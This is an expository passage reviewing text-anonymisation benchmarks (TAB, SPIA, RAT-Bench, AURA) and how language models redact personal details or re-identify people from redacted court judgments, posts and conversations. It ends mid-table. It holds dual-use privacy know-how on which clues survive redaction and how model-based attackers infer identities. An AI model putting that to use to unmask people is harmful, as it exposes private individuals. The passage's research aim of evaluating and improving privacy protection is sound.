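The paper's example, an invented patient, shows problems that the scores do not reflect. His wife is "the head librarian at the local community college" in the original note and "the headed librarian at the same community college" in the rewritten one. Anyone who works at the college would still recognize her. The patient has a chronic lung disease, and the original note records that he smoked a pack a day for 30 years ("Tobacco 1ppd x 30 years"). DP-IPI changed this to "Alcohol 1ppd x 50 months".

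## Court judgments: hiding every mention of every person

The clinical studies scored each name or phrase separately. A detector that removed a patient's name in nine places and left it in a tenth would have a recall of 0.9, although anyone could still read the name. To check whether a detector has hidden a person throughout a text, researchers need texts in which annotators have linked all mentions of the same person.

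Pilán and colleagues built the Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB) from 1,268 English-language judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They chose judgments partly because the court publishes them in full, whereas researchers can rarely share hospital notes until somebody has replaced the real identifiers. Applicants to the court know that it will normally print their names, but they can ask for anonymity. The team left out judgments that the court had already anonymised. Judgments also describe people's jobs, illnesses, arrests and relatives in free prose. They mention applicants, witnesses, lawyers and officials together, while a hospital record is usually about one patient.

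### What the annotators marked and linked

Twelve law students at the University of Oslo marked the judgments, taking about 22 minutes for each. They worked only on the introduction and the statement of facts, which contain most of the personal details. For each judgment, they were given the name of one person to protect, who is the applicant in the published examples. They marked every personal detail, including job titles and diagnoses, and then decided which ones to mask so that nobody could identify that person from public knowledge. Public knowledge meant anything on the web except the judgment itself, because anyone could find the judgment by searching for a few of its phrases.

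The protected person's full name and the case number are direct identifiers. Dates, places, employers and other people's names are indirect identifiers if they would help to identify that person. A witness's name can stay in the text if it doesn't help to identify the protected person, so a detector can get a perfect score on TAB and still leave several people named.

The students did not mask every role noun. In a judgment about a doctor who had lost his job, one of them masked "consultant microbiologist" and the name of his laboratory but left the word "Director". Overall, the students masked 48% of demographic details, which include jobs, ages and diagnoses, and 90% of dates.

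Identical strings counted as the same entity unless a student decided otherwise. The students also linked different wordings of the same entity, such as "John Smith" and "Mr Smith", or "California Institute of Technology" and "CalTech". They made 5,689 such links, 1,741 of them between mentions of people. Most of those joined two forms of a name or title, such as "President of the Court" and "President". Pairs of students agreed closely on the links, with a kappa of 0.944, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

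Pilán and colleagues left pronouns out. If "John Smith" and "he" refer to the same man, a reader learns from "he" only that the person is male, so a detector rarely needs to remove it. They also keep "the applicant" in their examples, presumably for a similar reason.

The links therefore cover much less than the five mentions counted in the hospital note about Ruth Amadi's son. The students would have marked "Mr Pell" as a name, "headmaster" as a job and "Colby School" as an organisation. They could have linked "headmaster" to "Mr Pell", but links from a description to a name seem to have been rare. They would probably not have linked "the boy" to "Ruth Amadi's son", because neither phrase is a name or a title.

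### Entity recall and weighted precision

TAB's entity recall is the share of marked entities for which the detector has masked every mention:

ER = Σ 1(Tₑ ⊆ M) / Σ |E|

Here E is the set of entities one annotator masked in one document, Tₑ is the set of positions where entity e occurs, and M is the set of positions the detector masked. The term 1(…) is 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. Both sums run over all documents and annotators, and the upper sum also runs over the entities in E. Pilán and colleagues calculate the score separately for direct and indirect identifiers, because leaking a full name is much worse than leaking a nationality.

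Hiding every mention of a person is harder when the name occurs often. If a detector has a 95% chance of finding each mention, and its errors are independent, it has only a 36% chance of finding all 20 mentions of a name. In practice, a program that has found a name once can search for the same string throughout the text, so the difficult mentions are those worded differently.

For precision, TAB weights each masked token by how hard it would be to guess:

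WP = Σ 1(t ∈ T) × IC(t) / Σ IC(t), where IC(t) = −log Pr(t)

T is the set of tokens that the annotator masked. Both sums run over every token that the detector masked, for each document and annotator. Pr(t) is the probability that BERT assigns to the token, given only the unmasked text. A token with a probability of 0.001 has about ten times the weight of one with a probability of 0.5, so masking a predictable word unnecessarily lowers a detector's score only slightly.

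TAB keeps each annotator's choices instead of merging them into one answer, because different sets of deletions can protect a person equally well. On average, the student annotators masked 68% of what they had marked, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points between students. A detector can reach a recall of 1 only by masking everything that any student masked, which lowers its precision against those who masked less.

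Pilán and colleagues give a short invented example. In the first sentence, Mr John Doe, a British national, brings application no. 12345/67 against the Kingdom of Sweden on 1 October 2021. The second sentence describes him as a British researcher. Two annotators both mark the case number and the name as direct identifiers. For indirect identifiers, Annotator 1 chooses "British" and the date, while Annotator 2 chooses "Kingdom of Sweden", the date and "researcher".

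Longformer, a tagger the team fine-tuned on TAB, masks the case number, the date and both mentions of the name. Presidio masks the date, both mentions of the name and "Kingdom of Sweden", but leaves the case number. In the table, each sum gives Annotator 1's count first, and every token has the same weight.

| Score | Longformer | Presidio |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, direct identifiers | (2 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 1 | (1 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.5 |
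| Recall, indirect identifiers | (1 + 1) / (2 + 3) = 0.4 | (1 + 2) / (2 + 3) = 0.6 |
| Precision | (7 + 7) / (7 + 7) = 1 | (9 + 10) / (13 + 13) = 0.73 |

(The paper prints Presidio's first sum as 2 + 0, which gives the same 0.5.)

Presidio does better on indirect identifiers, but it leaves the case number unmasked, and anyone can look that up on the court's website. If it had also missed "Mr Doe" in the second sentence, its recall on direct identifiers would have dropped from 0.5 to 0, even though it masked "Mr John Doe" in the first.

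### The 2022 results

Pilán and colleagues tested Longformer, Presidio and a general named-entity detector on 127 judgments. The general detector was a RoBERTa tagger from spaCy, trained to find 18 entity types. The last two columns give ordinary recall and precision, without links or weights.

| Detector | Recall, direct | Recall, indirect | Weighted precision | Ordinary recall | Ordinary precision |
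|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer, fine-tuned on TAB | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.850 | 0.919 | 0.836 |
| General tagger | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.515 | 0.906 | 0.441 |
| Presidio, default | 0.460 | 0.758 | 0.790 | 0.707 | 0.761 |
| Presidio, with organisations | 0.463 | 0.802 | 0.609 | 0.782 | 0.542 |

Presidio's ordinary recall was 0.707, but it left more than half of the direct identifiers in the text. It had no rule for the court's case numbers and missed all of them. The general tagger happened to catch them because it labels plain numbers and the team had set it to mask any with at least four digits. If the case numbers had contained letters, it would probably have missed them too. A court using Presidio could fix this particular failure with one pattern rule.

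More than half of what the general tagger masked didn't need masking, because judgments mention many laws, institutions and officials that don't help anyone identify the applicant. Presidio also masked too much once the team switched on its category for organisations.

Longformer was better on every measure, but the team had trained it on 1,014 judgments marked by the same students. In training, they also weighted a missed token ten times as heavily as a needless deletion. On a separate development set of judgments, this weighting raised ordinary recall from 0.860 to 0.935 and lowered precision from 0.925 to 0.795.

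The amount of text the tagger could read at once affected precision even more. With the same weighting, Longformer's precision was 0.795 when it read up to 4,096 tokens at a time, but only 0.470 when it read 32. Recall was slightly higher with the short passages. A date is recognizable in any short passage, but it may take several paragraphs to establish whether it reveals anything about the applicant.

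Requiring a detector to mask every mention of an entity made less difference than one might expect. Longformer's ordinary recall was 0.919, and its entity recall on indirect identifiers was 0.916. This is partly because entities in TAB average only about 1.4 mentions, so many are mentioned only once.

Longformer made most of its errors on organisations, demographic details and miscellaneous facts. Pilán and colleagues explain that demographic and miscellaneous details aren't names and can take many forms. Their results do not separate job titles from ages or diagnoses, so Longformer's recall on role nouns is unknown. Organisations were difficult because the students often disagreed about whether to mask them. The name of a regional court, for example, may suggest where the applicant lives.

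The team tested whether the training carried over to other texts, using 553 Wikipedia biographies that averaged about four sentences. Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues (2022) had sampled these and marked them by hand in *Bootstrapping Text Anonymization Models with Distant Supervision*. Longformer found 99.9% of the direct identifiers and 92.3% of the indirect ones, while the general tagger found about 80% of each. But Longformer's weighted precision fell to 0.765, below the general tagger's 0.836, meaning it removed more text that could have stayed.

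### Scoring protection for everyone in a document

Deußer and colleagues count TAB among the field's significant contributions but warn that scores based on recall have limits. One is that a reader may still be able to infer a fact after a detector has removed the words that stated it. TAB also protects only one person per judgment. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a benchmark called SPIA, which measures what somebody could still infer about each person in a document.

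SPIA contains 144 of the TAB judgments and 531 short online posts from PANORAMA, a collection of synthetic texts about invented people. Annotators listed every person in each document and recorded up to 15 kinds of fact about them, such as name, sex, age, nationality, education, job and employer. The scores include only facts the annotators inferred with at least moderate certainty. The tests used all the judgments and 151 of the posts. On average, a judgment mentioned about four people and a post about two.

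After a method anonymises a text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as the attacker. It lists the people it can distinguish in the anonymised text and guesses the facts about each of them. GPT-4.1 mini then matches these people with those on the annotators' list. A correct guess scores 1, a vaguer one (for example, "California" for "Los Angeles") scores 0.5, and a wrong one scores 0.

Two measures summarise the results:

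CPR = 1 − ΣAᵢ / ΣOᵢ

IPR = (1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ/Oᵢ)

Oᵢ is the number of facts listed for person i, Aᵢ is the attacker's score for that person, and N is the number of people. The collective protection rate (CPR) gives every fact equal weight, while the individual protection rate (IPR) gives every person equal weight. For both rates, 1 means the attacker learned nothing.

Suppose annotators of the hospital note had listed a name and sex for Ruth Amadi, a sex for her son, and a name, sex, job and school for Mr Pell. With its four names and dates masked, the note still shows that the patient is a boy and that a headmaster, evidently a man, drove him in. The attacker gets three of the seven facts and four stay private, so CPR is 4/7, or 0.57. All of Ruth Amadi's facts stay private, none of her son's do and half of Mr Pell's do, so IPR is (1 + 0 + 0.5)/3, or 0.50.

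The boy's score is zero because the only fact listed for him is his sex, which on its own identifies nobody. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their measures give a person's sex as much weight as a passport number. Family ties hardly count, because the "relationship" category records only whether somebody is single, in a relationship, married, divorced or widowed. The fact that the patient is Ruth Amadi's son would not affect the score.

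Oh and colleagues compared four methods:

- Longformer, retrained without the judgments in the test.
- A redaction prompt in the style of DeID-GPT, which Liu and colleagues first tried on clinical notes. It lists eight kinds of detail, including job titles, and gives no worked examples. The model replaces each detail with "[redacted]".
- DP-Prompt, in which the model paraphrases the whole text with a lot of randomness to disguise the author's style.
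- Adversarial Anonymization, the iterative method from *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), in which a model guesses facts about one person and then edits the text to prevent those guesses. That person was the applicant in judgments and the author in posts.

They ran the last three methods on six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from OpenAI, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, and the open models Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B.

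### Applicants and everyone else

The table shows how well each combination protected people in the judgments. "Applicant" is the share of the applicant's facts that the attacker failed to infer, and "all" is the CPR for everyone in the judgment, including the applicant.

| Model | Redaction prompt: applicant | Redaction prompt: all | Adversarial: applicant | Adversarial: all | Paraphrase: applicant | Paraphrase: all |
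|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.638 | 0.674 | 0.450 | 0.359 | 0.047 | 0.137 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.504 | 0.430 | 0.480 | 0.432 | 0.032 | 0.132 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.628 | 0.650 | 0.472 | 0.362 | 0.067 | 0.452 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.623 | 0.570 | 0.342 | 0.308 | 0.081 | 0.346 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.495 | 0.396 | 0.510 | 0.511 | 0.154 | 0.578 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.536 | 0.519 | 0.396 | 0.339 | 0.212 | 0.684 |

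Longformer scored 0.384 for the applicant and 0.330 for everyone, although it masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers and 92.3% of the indirect ones. With the redaction prompt, GPT-4.1 left the attacker about half as much to infer as Longformer did, but it damaged the text more, scoring 0.754 for usefulness compared with Longformer's 0.874. Oh and colleagues calculate usefulness by averaging a model's ratings of readability and meaning with a measure of overlapping wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 may be the better compromise, with a usefulness score of 0.947 and a CPR of 0.570.

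A judgment that nobody had altered would not score zero, because the attacker makes mistakes. On the original judgments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 97% of the people and inferred 91% of the facts about them correctly, which implies a CPR of roughly 0.12. The paraphrases by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, at 0.137 and 0.132, were therefore hardly better than no protection at all. (Oh and colleagues call Longformer's 0.330 the lowest CPR, but their own table contains these lower ones.)

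Gemma's paraphrases have the highest CPR in the table, but the figure is misleading. They gave the applicant very little protection, and their usefulness score was only 0.540. If a paraphrase leaves out a minor figure, or describes one too vaguely for the attacker to distinguish, SPIA counts all of that person's facts as protected, which may explain Gemma's high CPR.

SPIA has no separate score for people other than the applicant. The gap between the applicant and everyone else must be larger than the table suggests, because the "all" column includes the applicant. With about four people per judgment, suppose that the applicant accounts for a quarter of the facts. The score for the others is then

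others = (all − 0.25 × applicant) / 0.75

For Adversarial Anonymization with Claude Sonnet 4.5, this gives about 0.33 for the others and 0.47 for the applicant, a gap of nearly 15 points rather than the 11 that Oh and colleagues report. For the redaction prompt with GPT-4.1, the others score slightly higher than the applicant, at about 0.69 compared with 0.64. These figures are rough. Applicants probably have more facts listed than other people, and if so, the gap for Adversarial Anonymization is even larger.

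Oh and colleagues attribute the inequality to methods that concentrate on one person, but that is probably only part of the explanation. It fits Adversarial Anonymization, which tells the model to prevent guesses about the applicant and change as little else as possible. The redaction prompt singles nobody out, yet with four of the six models it also protected the applicant better than it protected everyone taken together, by ten points with Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over the six models, the difference was about six points for Adversarial Anonymization and three for the redaction prompt.

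The kinds of facts involved may explain some of the rest. Many of the other people in a judgment are lawyers, judges and government agents. Oh and colleagues point out that a model may remove the word "lawyer" but leave "representing the applicant", from which a reader can infer the person's profession and therefore a university degree. Both inferences count as leaks, but neither would harm most lawyers. The same score for witnesses or relatives could mean serious harm, and SPIA's published results do not separate them from the professionals.

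With five of the six models, the redaction prompt protected the applicant better than Adversarial Anonymization did, even though Adversarial Anonymization concentrates on the applicant. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which often left the names of organisations in place when given the redaction prompt.

The online posts showed the reverse pattern. Adversarial Anonymization with GPT-4.1 scored 0.795 for the author and 0.870 for everyone, and the other five models also scored higher for everyone. Posts usually mention other people in connection with the author, so one edit can protect both. In one example, "Married life with Lisa" became "Life with others", which hides the author's marriage and Lisa's name.

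Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have seen some of the judgments during training, since they are on the web. TAB's annotators could disregard the published judgment when deciding what counted as public knowledge, but a model can't reliably disregard its training data. Some of the facts it seemed to infer may have come from memory, so the scores for judgments may be too low. This should affect comparisons between methods less. When Oh and colleagues used GPT-4.1 or Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker instead, the methods ranked in nearly the same order.

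### Do language models find every mention of a person?

No preprint appears to report a language model's recall on coreferent mentions alone, such as "Doe" after "Mr John Doe", or "the boy" after "Ruth Amadi's son", though a medical journal may have published a figure.

SPIA has the nearest figures, because Oh and colleagues also calculated TAB's entity recall. With the redaction prompt, all six models scored 1.00 on direct identifiers in the judgments, so the output contained no form of an applicant's name that the students had marked for masking as a direct identifier. This is good evidence that models given such a prompt remove both the short and full forms of a name. It doesn't show that they do this better than a fine-tuned tagger, since Longformer scored 0.997 on the same judgments.

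Paraphrasing was far less reliable. GPT-4.1 scored 0.353 on direct identifiers with DP-Prompt, so nearly two-thirds of them remained in at least one place. The prompt asked only for a paraphrase and did not mention names.

For the prompted methods, a program searched the output for each marked string. If a model had changed "Mr Doe" to "Mr Dole", the search would have found nothing and counted the name as hidden. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) similarly measures the share of marked strings in TAB that no longer appear in the output. This kind of search works well when the model leaves the rest of the text unchanged, but a paraphrase can drop the exact words and keep the information.

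The redaction prompt scored between 0.895 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.991 with GPT-4.1 on indirect identifiers. These include job titles, the names of relatives and witnesses, and anything else that might help to identify the applicant. About half of the indirect identifiers marked in TAB are dates, and only 4% are demographic details such as job titles. A model that missed all the demographic details but found everything else would still score about 0.96.

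These results suggest that a model with a redaction prompt would remove both "Mr Pell" and a later "Pell" from the hospital note. They don't show whether it would recognise "the headmaster of Colby School" as the same man, or "the boy" as Ruth Amadi's son. To find out, researchers would first have to link more descriptions to names in the TAB judgments, because the students linked so few, and then report recall for descriptions separately from recall for names.

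## Re-identification tests: what can still be inferred after redaction

In a motivated intruder test, someone reads a redacted text and tries to work out who it is about. Since 2023, that reader has often been a language model. One such test, SPIA, measured what an attacker could infer about everyone in a court judgment. In others, researchers have asked models to name the person, or have estimated how likely a correct identification was.

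### Celebrities described without their names

Textwash is an open-source named-entity detector built on BERT. It replaces each item it finds with a numbered tag, using the same tag for every "John" in a text. Its 11 categories include occupations and a catch-all for other identifying details. Kleinberg and colleagues, who developed Textwash, asked 200 people to write short descriptions of celebrities, ran the tool on the resulting 1,080 texts about 20 people, and had 222 volunteers guess who each text described. In *Man vs the machine*, Patsakis and Lykousas (2023) gave the same redacted texts to GPT-3.5.

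The volunteers had identified the celebrity in 285 texts, or 26%. GPT-3.5 identified 784, or 73%, and a second guess at the rest raised its total to 80%. Some of its apparent mistakes led the researchers to discover that the answer key had eight descriptions of J. K. Rowling and Sam Smith under the wrong name.

Celebrities are an extreme case. Patsakis and Lykousas chose them because the information was public and GPT-3.5's training data probably included a great deal about them. GPT-3.5 could not have named an unknown patient this way. But the result does show how much background knowledge can help a reader identify someone, and a teacher at Colby School has that kind of knowledge about Mr Pell.

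The researchers also tried GPT-3.5 as the redactor. When it rewrote the original descriptions, it called Adele "a well-known singer and songwriter" who went to school with "other notable people". These versions read better than Textwash's tags, but GPT-3.5 could still identify the person described in 68% of them, given two guesses.

In a further test, GPT-3.5 listed the revealing words and a program deleted them. The researchers ran this only on the 784 descriptions whose subjects GPT-3.5 had already identified after Textwash redaction, and it identified the subject again in 459 of them (59%). They call this a substantial improvement, but the comparison favours the new method because Textwash had by definition failed on all 784. Across all 1,080 descriptions, the re-identification rate for the new method could be from 42.5% to 70%, depending on how many subjects GPT-3.5 would identify in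 the 296 descriptions left out.

Many of the words that GPT-3.5 listed and Textwash left in were role nouns, such as "singer", "author" and "footballer". Textwash has a category for occupations, but it left "singer", "writer", "actor" and "film producer" in Mick Jagger's description. Textwash removed 2,365 pronouns, while GPT-3.5 listed only 59. However, Textwash missed "they", which is a strong clue to Sam Smith's identity.

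### From guesses to a risk score

Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) used US census data in *RAT-Bench* to estimate the risk for people who aren't famous. They drew 100 records from the American Community Survey, which describe real people without naming them. From each record they took five of nine indirect identifiers: state, sex, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. The survey gives only ages, so they made up the day and month of birth. They then added one invented direct identifier: a name, address, email address, phone number, credit card number or social security number.

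GPT-4.1 turned each profile into a conversation at a medical appointment, with a chatbot or in a meeting, and wrote three versions of it. In the plain version, a speaker might say "I live in the state of California". In the odd version, this becomes "I've been in cali for as long as I remember", and phone numbers may be written out in words. In the implied version, the speaker only mentions taking the BART, a railway around San Francisco, to work. Direct identifiers, such as phone numbers, appear only in the plain and odd versions because they can't be implied.

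After a tool has redacted the text, GPT-4.1 acts as the attacker and guesses each of the facts. The risk R for that person is then

R = 1, if the attacker recovers any direct identifier

R = κ, otherwise

κ is the probability that a person in the US population who fits all the correctly guessed facts is the right person. If n people fit, κ is roughly 1/n. For example, if 400 women in the country share a patient's state, race and occupation, an attacker who knows only these facts has a one in 400 chance of picking the right woman. If the text also gives her date of birth, she may be the only one who fits, and κ is then close to 1. Recall weights a missed date of birth and a missed mention of her sex equally.

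Krčo and colleagues count a person as re-identified if R is above 0.2. This one-in-five threshold comes from a common rule for releasing data that every record must look the same as at least four others. NHS England's standard for health data uses the same rule. The researchers call the threshold lenient because guidance for humanitarian data puts the acceptable risk at 5% or lower. Changing the threshold hardly altered the ranking of the tools.

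They also chose people who were easy to identify, requiring that the five facts alone give a κ above 0.9. The rates below are therefore for unusual people whose conversations reveal a lot about them.

### Plain, odd and implied identifiers

The table shows the percentage of people the attacker re-identified. Scrubadub, UniNER and GLiNER are other named-entity detectors. The two prompts are described below.

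| Tool | Plain | Odd | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 100 | 98 | 32 |
| Azure | 22 | 33 | 21 |
| Textwash | 39 | 55 | 32 |
| Presidio | 41 | 77 | 30 |
| Scrubadub | 37 | 89 | 29 |
| UniNER | 41 | 81 | 37 |
| GLiNER | 67 | 71 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1, Anthropic prompt | 26 | 58 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic prompt | 48 | 64 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Anthropic prompt | 37 | 72 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1, Rescriber prompt | 45 | 76 | 30 |
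| Llama 3.1 8B, Rescriber prompt | 36 | 63 | 25 |

On plain identifiers, Azure and GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt differ by four texts in 100, which could easily be chance. Azure's lead on odd identifiers, 33% against 58%, is too large to attribute to chance.

The baseline for the implied column is 32%, the rate for unredacted texts. Presidio made almost no difference at 30%, and UniNER's higher rate of 37% is presumably noise. Even GPT-4.1 prevented only about two in five of the attacks that succeed on unredacted texts. In one text, it left in a school trip to the "Tech Museum in San Jose", which reveals the state.

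Finding role nouns isn't enough, because the surrounding text can reveal the same information. Llama masked "husband" where a patient said that he had died two winters ago and that she now lived alone, so a reader can still tell that she is a widow. Azure masked "worker" at the end of a job description but left "gaming services" before it.

### Are language models more robust?

Krčo and colleagues' overall figures don't support their conclusion that language models are generally more robust than named-entity detectors, "maintaining equal performance for hard identifiers" ("hard" means written in odd forms). GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt went from 26% on plain identifiers to 58% on odd ones, while Azure went from 22% to 33%. The five set-ups with language models averaged 38% on plain identifiers and 67% on odd ones, and the six named-entity detectors averaged 41% and 68%.

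The claim is better supported for direct identifiers alone. In plain texts, most tools removed direct identifiers, and the attacker succeeded mainly by using indirect ones. In odd texts, Presidio and Scrubadub failed mostly because they missed direct identifiers, such as an email address with "at" and "dot" written as words. Language models were much better at recognising such identifiers.

The language models were still far from reliable. In a separate test, texts contained one, three or five direct identifiers and no indirect ones. When a text had one identifier in plain form, GPT-4.1 missed it 1% of the time. When a text had three in unusual forms, GPT-4.1 did best of the four tools tested, but the attacker still re-identified 60% of people. If its errors were independent, it must have missed about a quarter of the identifiers. This is hard to reconcile with what Krčo and colleagues say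 elsewhere, that language models often kept near-perfect recall on unusual forms. In one of their examples, GPT-4.1 left a complete phone number in the text because the speaker had said it in words.

Every tool did badly on indirect identifiers. Most hid the date of birth in at least 30 to 40% of cases, and some also did fairly well on state and race when the text stated them plainly. The tools rarely hid the other facts, such as occupation and marital status, in more than 20% of cases. When texts contained no direct identifiers but all nine indirect ones, written in unusual ways, the attacker re-identified more than 60% of people, whichever of the four tools had redacted the texts.

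### What the prompt asks for

GPT-4.1's weakness on indirect identifiers may be largely due to its prompt, which Anthropic published as a "PII purifier". The prompt instructs the model to remove all personally identifying information, even if someone has disguised it with spaces or line breaks. Its examples are names, phone numbers and addresses, and it does not mention jobs or marriages.

Krčo and colleagues added the missing types to the prompt and tried it on 50 of the texts. They also tried a prompt that replaces a conversation with a summary of at most two sentences. It comes from Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its chatbot.

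| Prompt for GPT-4.1 | Plain | Odd | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | 30 | 56 | 18 |
| Anthropic's, naming the six direct identifiers | 40 | 54 | 18 |
| Anthropic's, naming all 15 identifiers | 14 | 42 | 16 |
| Clio summary | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Naming all 15 identifiers in the prompt halved the re-identification rate for texts that stated them plainly, but made little difference for texts that only implied them. The rate rose from 30% to 40% when the prompt named only direct identifiers, but that is a difference of five texts and may be chance. Clio was by far the safest, but its two-sentence output would be of little use to a psychiatrist.

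The Rescriber prompt comes from a tool that helps people remove personal details from their messages to chatbots. It lists 20 types of information and asks the model for a list of strings instead of a rewritten text. One might expect the longer list to help, but GPT-4.1 did much worse with it, at 45, 76 and 30%. Llama did slightly better on odd identifiers and slightly worse on implied ones. (In an appendix, Krčo and colleagues write that both models improved with the Rescriber prompt, which contradicts their own results for GPT-4.1.)

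The prompt may explain some of this. It restricts the model to the 20 types it lists, which don't include occupation. It also limits the model to listing each item once, in the shortest possible form, so a program that searches for those strings can miss the same fact worded differently.

### Damage to the text and computing cost

Krčo and colleagues used BLEU to measure how much of the original text survived, as Kuo and colleagues had in Oxford. They found that Azure lowered re-identification risk by deleting heavily, while GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt removed identifying details more precisely. GPT-4.1's advantage disappears on ROUGE, another measure of shared wording, where it scored 0.923, Azure 0.928 and Textwash, the best of the three, 0.969.

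Azure masked too much, including "patient", "day" and "two weeks", but one printed example suggests that the researchers' set-up caused some of the excess. In that example, "know" became "k\*\*\*" and "honestly" became "h\*\*\*stly". Azure had apparently flagged "now" and "one", and a program then masked those letters wherever they occurred, the same fault as in NAV's code. Masking only the positions Azure flagged would avoid this. It might also make Azure look less safe, because searching for every occurrence also masks repeats of a real name that the detector found only once.

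GLiNER may also have done poorly because it couldn't process a whole transcript at once. In the researchers' example, it masked a lot near the beginning but nothing in the second half, where the speaker gives a phone number.

Language models needed more computing than the named-entity detectors, and Krčo and colleagues doubt that the larger models are affordable for very large collections. For texts that mostly state identifiers plainly, the Azure and GPT-4.1 results give little reason to pay more for a language model if privacy is the only concern. The case for a language model is stronger if people write numbers in unusual ways or use a language the detector handles badly.

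Presidio's rate on a set of 50 plain texts varied widely by language, from 48% in English to 86% in Chinese and 88% in Spanish. GPT-4.1 stayed between 24 and 26% in all three languages, and Azure between 14 and 16%. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) extended the benchmark to Malaysia, using local census data and identifier formats. Two language models reduced the risk from plain and odd identifiers to 23–29% in Malaysian English and Bahasa Malaysia, with BLEU scores of 0.77 to 0.94. The other tools either left a high risk or deleted far too much, especially in Bahasa Malaysia.

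### Guessing, rewriting and guessing again

A redactor could also use the attacker's guesses to decide what to change, as in Adversarial Anonymization, the method Oh and colleagues tested on court judgments. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, designed it for online comments, where the clues are often indirect. In their example, somebody writes "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released. Now I am 25". A detector that masks one sentence has a recall of about one half, but the other sentence still reveals the writer's age.

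The user first lists the attributes to hide, such as age, sex and location. One model then reads the text and guesses each attribute, explaining which clues it used. A second model receives the guesses and rewrites the passages behind them, by removing details or making them vaguer. The first model attacks the new version, and so on:

tᵢ₊₁ = rewrite(tᵢ, guesses from tᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the text after i rounds. The process stops when the first model can no longer guess any attribute on the list, or after a fixed number of rounds. Both models see only the latest version.

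Staab and colleagues tested this on comments from 426 Reddit users whose attributes people had labelled by hand. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after Azure had masked the comments. Its accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds of the new method with GPT-4, and to 41.6% after five. GPT-4 protected people less well when it rewrote the comments five times without the guesses than when it rewrote them twice with the guesses.

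Precise locations were easier to hide than broad ones. After three rounds of redaction, GPT-4 could correctly guess only 1.3% of cities, compared with 24.6% after Azure's redaction, but it still guessed 46.1% of countries. Sometimes it guessed correctly from weak evidence. For example, if a comment discusses shades of lipstick, a model will guess that the writer is a woman even after every direct mention of her sex is removed.

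Fifty people rated a sample of the results on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave GPT-4's versions 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preserving the meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for Azure's. GPT-4's score for meaning fell with each round, from 0.79 after the first to 0.67 after the third. Each round cost up to 3.5 cents per comment, so three rounds on 100,000 comments could cost about $10,000. Staab and colleagues accept that masking may suit patient records and legal documents better, because their readers need to know that nothing else has changed.

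Krčo and colleagues ran the method on their benchmark with four different attribute lists, using GPT-4.1 for both roles.

| Attributes on the list | Plain | Odd | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 in the benchmark | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| Those 15 and ten others | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Five of the 15, chosen at random | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| Presidio's list | 56 | 84 | 26 |

With the benchmark's own list, the method beat every tool in the main comparison on plain and odd identifiers. But this is close to giving it the exam questions, because the final attacker was the same model, looking for the same 15 attributes. With Presidio's list, the rate on plain identifiers rose from 2 to 56%, which is higher than the 41% for Presidio itself. (All the percentages are even numbers, which suggests that this test used only 50 texts, so the gap between 56 and 41% is uncertain.)

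The ten extra attributes did little harm, so a user who isn't sure what a text might reveal should probably list too many attributes rather than too few. But a hospital redacting the note about Ruth Amadi's son would still have had to think of listing "who brought the patient in".

### One model in three roles

GPT-4.1 wrote the RAT-Bench texts, attacked all of them and redacted some of them. A model may be better at picking up hints that it wrote itself, which would make the implied texts look more dangerous than they are. It may also be better at redacting those hints, which would make GPT-4.1 look like a better redaction tool than it is. The published results can't show how large either effect is. Krčo and colleagues tried newer attackers, but GPT-5 often refused to guess. A stronger model that did guess would probably get more than 32% of the implied texts right.

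The texts are also artificial. In one, a patient who sometimes stays up late doing homework gives his date of birth as 26 November 2025. Few real conversations contain five census facts and a credit card number. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing tools than for predicting how many of a hospital's patients somebody could identify.

RAT-Bench understates the risk in one respect, because apart from direct identifiers it counts only nine facts, all from a census form. A mention of an illness, a car crash or a lift to hospital from a headmaster would not affect the score. Like TAB, RAT-Bench also considers only one person per text.

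### Attackers that can search the web

An attacker that can search the web doesn't need to have read about somebody in training, because it can check small details against public pages. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested defences against such attackers, using a public collection of 1,250 interviews in which professionals told Anthropic how they work with AI. An earlier attack had linked each of 53 interviews to a particular person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors, and the study tested whether redaction would prevent this.

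Their own method, AURA, first uses a model to look for details in each interview that could identify the speaker, and adds them to a standard list of eight attributes. AURA then runs the guess-and-rewrite loop of Staab and colleagues, but only to find the passages that need changing. A model writes several sets of replacements for those passages and leaves the rest of the interview unchanged. AURA picks the set that leaks least, and breaks ties by choosing the set that keeps the most useful information.

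The table shows how many of the 53 interviews each attacker could still link to the right person. The last column measures usefulness as the share of 4,758 pairings that another model could still recover. Each pairing matches a fact about the speaker with a point from the interview.

| Defence | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
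| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
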